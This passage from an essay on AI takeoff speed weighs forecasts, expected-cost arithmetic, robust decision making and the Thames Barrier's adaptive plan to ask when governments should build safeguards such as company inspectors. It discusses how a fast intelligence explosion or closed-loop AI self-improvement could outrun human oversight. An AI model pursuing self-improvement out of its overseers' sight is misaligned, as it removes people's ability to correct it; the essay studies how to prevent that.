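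Lewandowsky and colleagues describe similar objections to the precautionary principle, the rule that people should avoid a potentially harmful activity even while the size of the harm is uncertain. Taken to an extreme, the principle could ban anything that might conceivably do harm. It also gives no guidance when the precaution is itself dangerous, such as building nuclear power stations to cut emissions. Slowing AI could delay medical treatments, help a rival country catch up, or give officials powers they later misuse. These harms are uncertain too, and if they grow faster than their causes, the convex-harm argument counts against acting early as well as for it.

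One protection is to ask for more than a frightening possibility. A risk has a better claim on public money if it has a mechanism that critics can examine, some evidence that it is working, and a probability that informed doubters don't consider negligible. Fast takeoff does fairly well on these tests. METR has measured an acceleration at one company, and even Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within three years at 10% or more.

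The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, defends what he calls responsible AI scepticism. A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle match any human ability, but doubts that AI research will soon feed on itself, quickly produce superintelligence and transform the world almost at once. Williams is broadly sympathetic to this position, partly because such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Yet he knows of no knockdown argument for it. He concludes that sceptics "must allow that the crazy AI people might be right" and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. (He says he means "crazy" affectionately.)

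He also notes that in 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that AI achieved one in July 2025. This is a reason not to plan as if a sceptic's low probability were zero, though one surprise doesn't prove that the forecasters' method was bad.

Naam also accepts that he may be wrong. He notes that other forecasters have underestimated AI and writes, "I could well be next." He wants better data and hopes people will "stay open to breakthroughs that could change the picture". Someone who shares his view can still support measures that would matter if it turned out to be wrong.

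The dispute over takeoff speed matters a lot to anyone building a safeguard, because they need to know whether they will have months or years to finish it. The blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, wondered whether the dispute mattered much in practice, because he thought the AI of 2040 would look godlike either way.

### Planning for a broad range of dates

Toby Ord's 2026 essay is about when transformative AI will arrive rather than how long takeoff will last, but it addresses the same temptation to wait. Ord thinks most people should consider a broad range of dates plausible because experts continue to disagree. His own median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to 100 years away.

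He warns officials against two mistakes. The first is picking whichever credible date suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't, even though that is the likelier outcome. The second is waiting for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until the events have begun and only crude responses are left.

Ord wants governments to do more in case AI arrives early, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk neglect the possibility that it arrives late. By 2035 the leading companies and governments could be different and unemployment could be in double digits, so a plan tailored to today's politics might be useless. Slow projects, such as founding a research field, can also achieve much more than quick ones. Ord had thought it was too late to write another book, since a book needs about five years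 to have much effect. But he gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book would keep 80% of its expected value.

One commenter accepted much of this but thought most people should still focus on early arrival because it is more dangerous, fewer people are prepared for it, and it is easier to design work for a world that resembles the present. Work aimed at early dates also tends to remain useful if AI comes later, more so than work aimed at later dates does if AI comes early. The commenter gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

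If there is a 25% chance that AI comes early, a project that helps only in that case has to do three times as much good as a rival that helps only if AI comes late, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. If the early project also does half as much good as the rival when AI comes late, it has to do only one and a half times as much when AI comes early, since 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.75. Ord could reply that the best slow projects do several times as much good as the average one. Neither side has measured these multipliers, and the answer will differ from person to person, because a student choosing a doctorate has different options from a minister with a budget to spend this year.

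Another commenter disputed Ord's claim that specialists already hedge against early arrival. This commenter thought that too much research would help only if there is plenty of time, and that too little work aimed to slow AI down.

Another reason to prepare for a fast takeoff first is that governments can adapt to a slow one as it happens, but they can't prepare for a fast one after it is over. Mowshowitz rejects any plan that would take too long if the crucial events happen in 2027, and also any plan that collapses if they don't. A plan to spend a government's whole budget on a one-year emergency would fail his second test.

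### A safeguard that takes a year

A forecast is easier to use when compared with how long a response takes. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that takeoff from an Automated Coder (AC) to superintelligence would last less than a year. Suppose a government needs a year to put independent inspectors in every leading AI company, because it has to pass the law, hire people and give them access. If it starts when AC arrives, there is at least a 30% chance, on his forecast, that the inspectors will come too late.

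The real figure is higher, because inspectors who start work a week before superintelligence won't achieve much, and because someone has to notice that takeoff has begun. The total delay is

time to notice + time to decide + time to set up.

If noticing and deciding take six months, the delay is eighteen months. Lifland gave a 60% chance that takeoff would last less than three years. If we spread his probability evenly between one year and three, the chance of being too late is about 38%.

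Suppose hiring the inspectors costs 10 at any time, and they would prevent a loss of 100 if they were ready in time. Starting now costs 10. Starting when AC arrives costs 10 plus 30% of 100, or 40, but only if AC does arrive. If the chance of that is q, the expected cost of waiting is 40q, so starting now is better when q is above 25%.

This assumes that inspectors hired now would still be useful when AC arrives, which is doubtful if AC is fifteen years away. A government could instead pass the law now, agree on the terms of access and train a small team. If these steps cut the remaining set-up time from a year to two months, only a much shorter takeoff would end before inspections could begin.

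By the same calculation, waiting to learn more usually makes sense for a government when a measure takes a month to introduce, costs a lot and is hard to reverse. The decision doesn't require agreement on the 30%. Someone who says 10% should still see at least a one-in-ten chance that the safeguard, which takes a year to introduce, will come too late, and can judge whether that is acceptable.

### Plans that hold up across many futures

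Lempert and colleagues developed a method called robust decision making for cases where people can't agree on the odds. Analysts start with a plan, test it in many possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again.

A small version with made-up numbers shows how this works. The figures are total losses, including the cost of the plan:

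| Plan | Takeoff under 1 year | 1 to 5 years | Over 5 years | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait for takeoff to begin | 100 | 20 | 5 | 60 |
| Build every safeguard now | 40 | 35 | 30 | 25 |
| Do the slow steps now and the rest on warning | 50 | 22 | 10 | 10 |

Regret is how much worse a plan does than the best plan in a given future. In a fast takeoff, waiting loses 100 and building everything loses 40, so the regret of waiting is 60. The third plan is never the best, but its regret is small in every future.

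Probabilities can come in at the end. The third plan is better than waiting by 50 in a fast takeoff and worse by at most 5 otherwise, so waiting is better only if the chance of a fast takeoff is below about 9%. A sceptic who puts that chance at 15% and an enthusiast who puts it at 60% can therefore choose the same plan.

The method still relies on judgment because someone has to decide which futures go in the table. Adding a column for a takeoff that lasts one afternoon could change the ranking. The worry about imagined disasters applies here too, so analysts need to justify each column.

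### The Thames and its warning signs

Planners can also decide in advance what they will do if conditions change, an approach called adaptive pathways. London's flood defence is the standard example. The Thames Barrier began operating in 1982, almost thirty years after the 1953 flood that prompted it. When the Environment Agency planned for the rest of this century, it couldn't know how far the sea would rise, and it didn't want to build an enormous new barrier that London might never need.

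Its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, adopted in 2012, sets out several routes, from raising the existing walls to building a new barrier. Each works up to a certain rise in water level. The agency monitors indicators such as sea level, storm surges and the condition of the defences, and it can switch routes or act sooner if they change. It aims to decide by 2040 how to replace or upgrade the Thames Barrier, and to have the new or upgraded barrier working by 2070. After its first ten-year review, it moved the date for raising defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

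The lead time determines when a warning has to come. If a new barrier takes thirty years and the sea rises by 1 cm a year, work must start while the water is still 30 cm below the level the old barrier can handle, or 60 cm below it if the sea rises by 2 cm a year.

Takeoff is harder because the pace itself may change quickly. Suppose that takeoff consists of ten doublings of AI capability and the first takes a year, as in the earlier calculations:

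| When the warning comes | Time left if each doubling takes 70% as long as the last | Time left if each takes 20% longer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After 2 doublings | about 18 months | about 24 years |
| After 5 doublings | less than 6 months | about 18 years |

In the fast case, a warning after five doublings would come too late for a safeguard that takes a year to put in place. A warning after two doublings would be early enough, but the fast and slow cases are still hard to tell apart at that point, so acting on it means accepting false alarms.

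### Would the signs of takeoff come in time?

The most direct sign would be a measured rise in the speed of AI research, such as the doubling that Anthropic uses as a threshold. But in a six-month takeoff, an investigation as long as METR's eleven weeks would take more than two-fifths of the time available. And if Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, as METR thought plausible, the sign appeared months before anyone outside the company could see it. Measurements would have to be routine and reach outsiders within weeks.

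A rising share of automated research is another possible sign of an intelligence explosion. In September 2026, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI had automated, which showed none at the highest level of automation. Narayanan warned against reading the chart as a sign of an explosion. He argues that companies can delegate tasks to AI without automating the whole process, and can automate the whole process without making progress much faster. He points out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release products only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, and thinks this bottleneck helps them stay in control.

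His objection is a good reason to match the response to how reliable the sign is. A jump in automation could trigger modest steps, such as monthly measurements and putting inspectors on standby. More burdensome restrictions could wait for stronger evidence, such as two successive doublings that each took much less time than the one before.

Narayanan suggests that regulators pay particular attention to closed-loop research, in which AI builds better AI without people involved. He thinks this is arguably a better target than how much computing power a company uses. OpenAI has also written that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely".

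A closed loop might come too late to serve as an alarm, since a fast takeoff could be nearly over by then. But unlike sea-level rise, closing the loop is a company's choice, so a government could require the company to show that its safeguards work before removing people from the process. Enforcing that rule would require inspectors with a legal right of access. METR, for example, saw Anthropic's data only with the company's permission.
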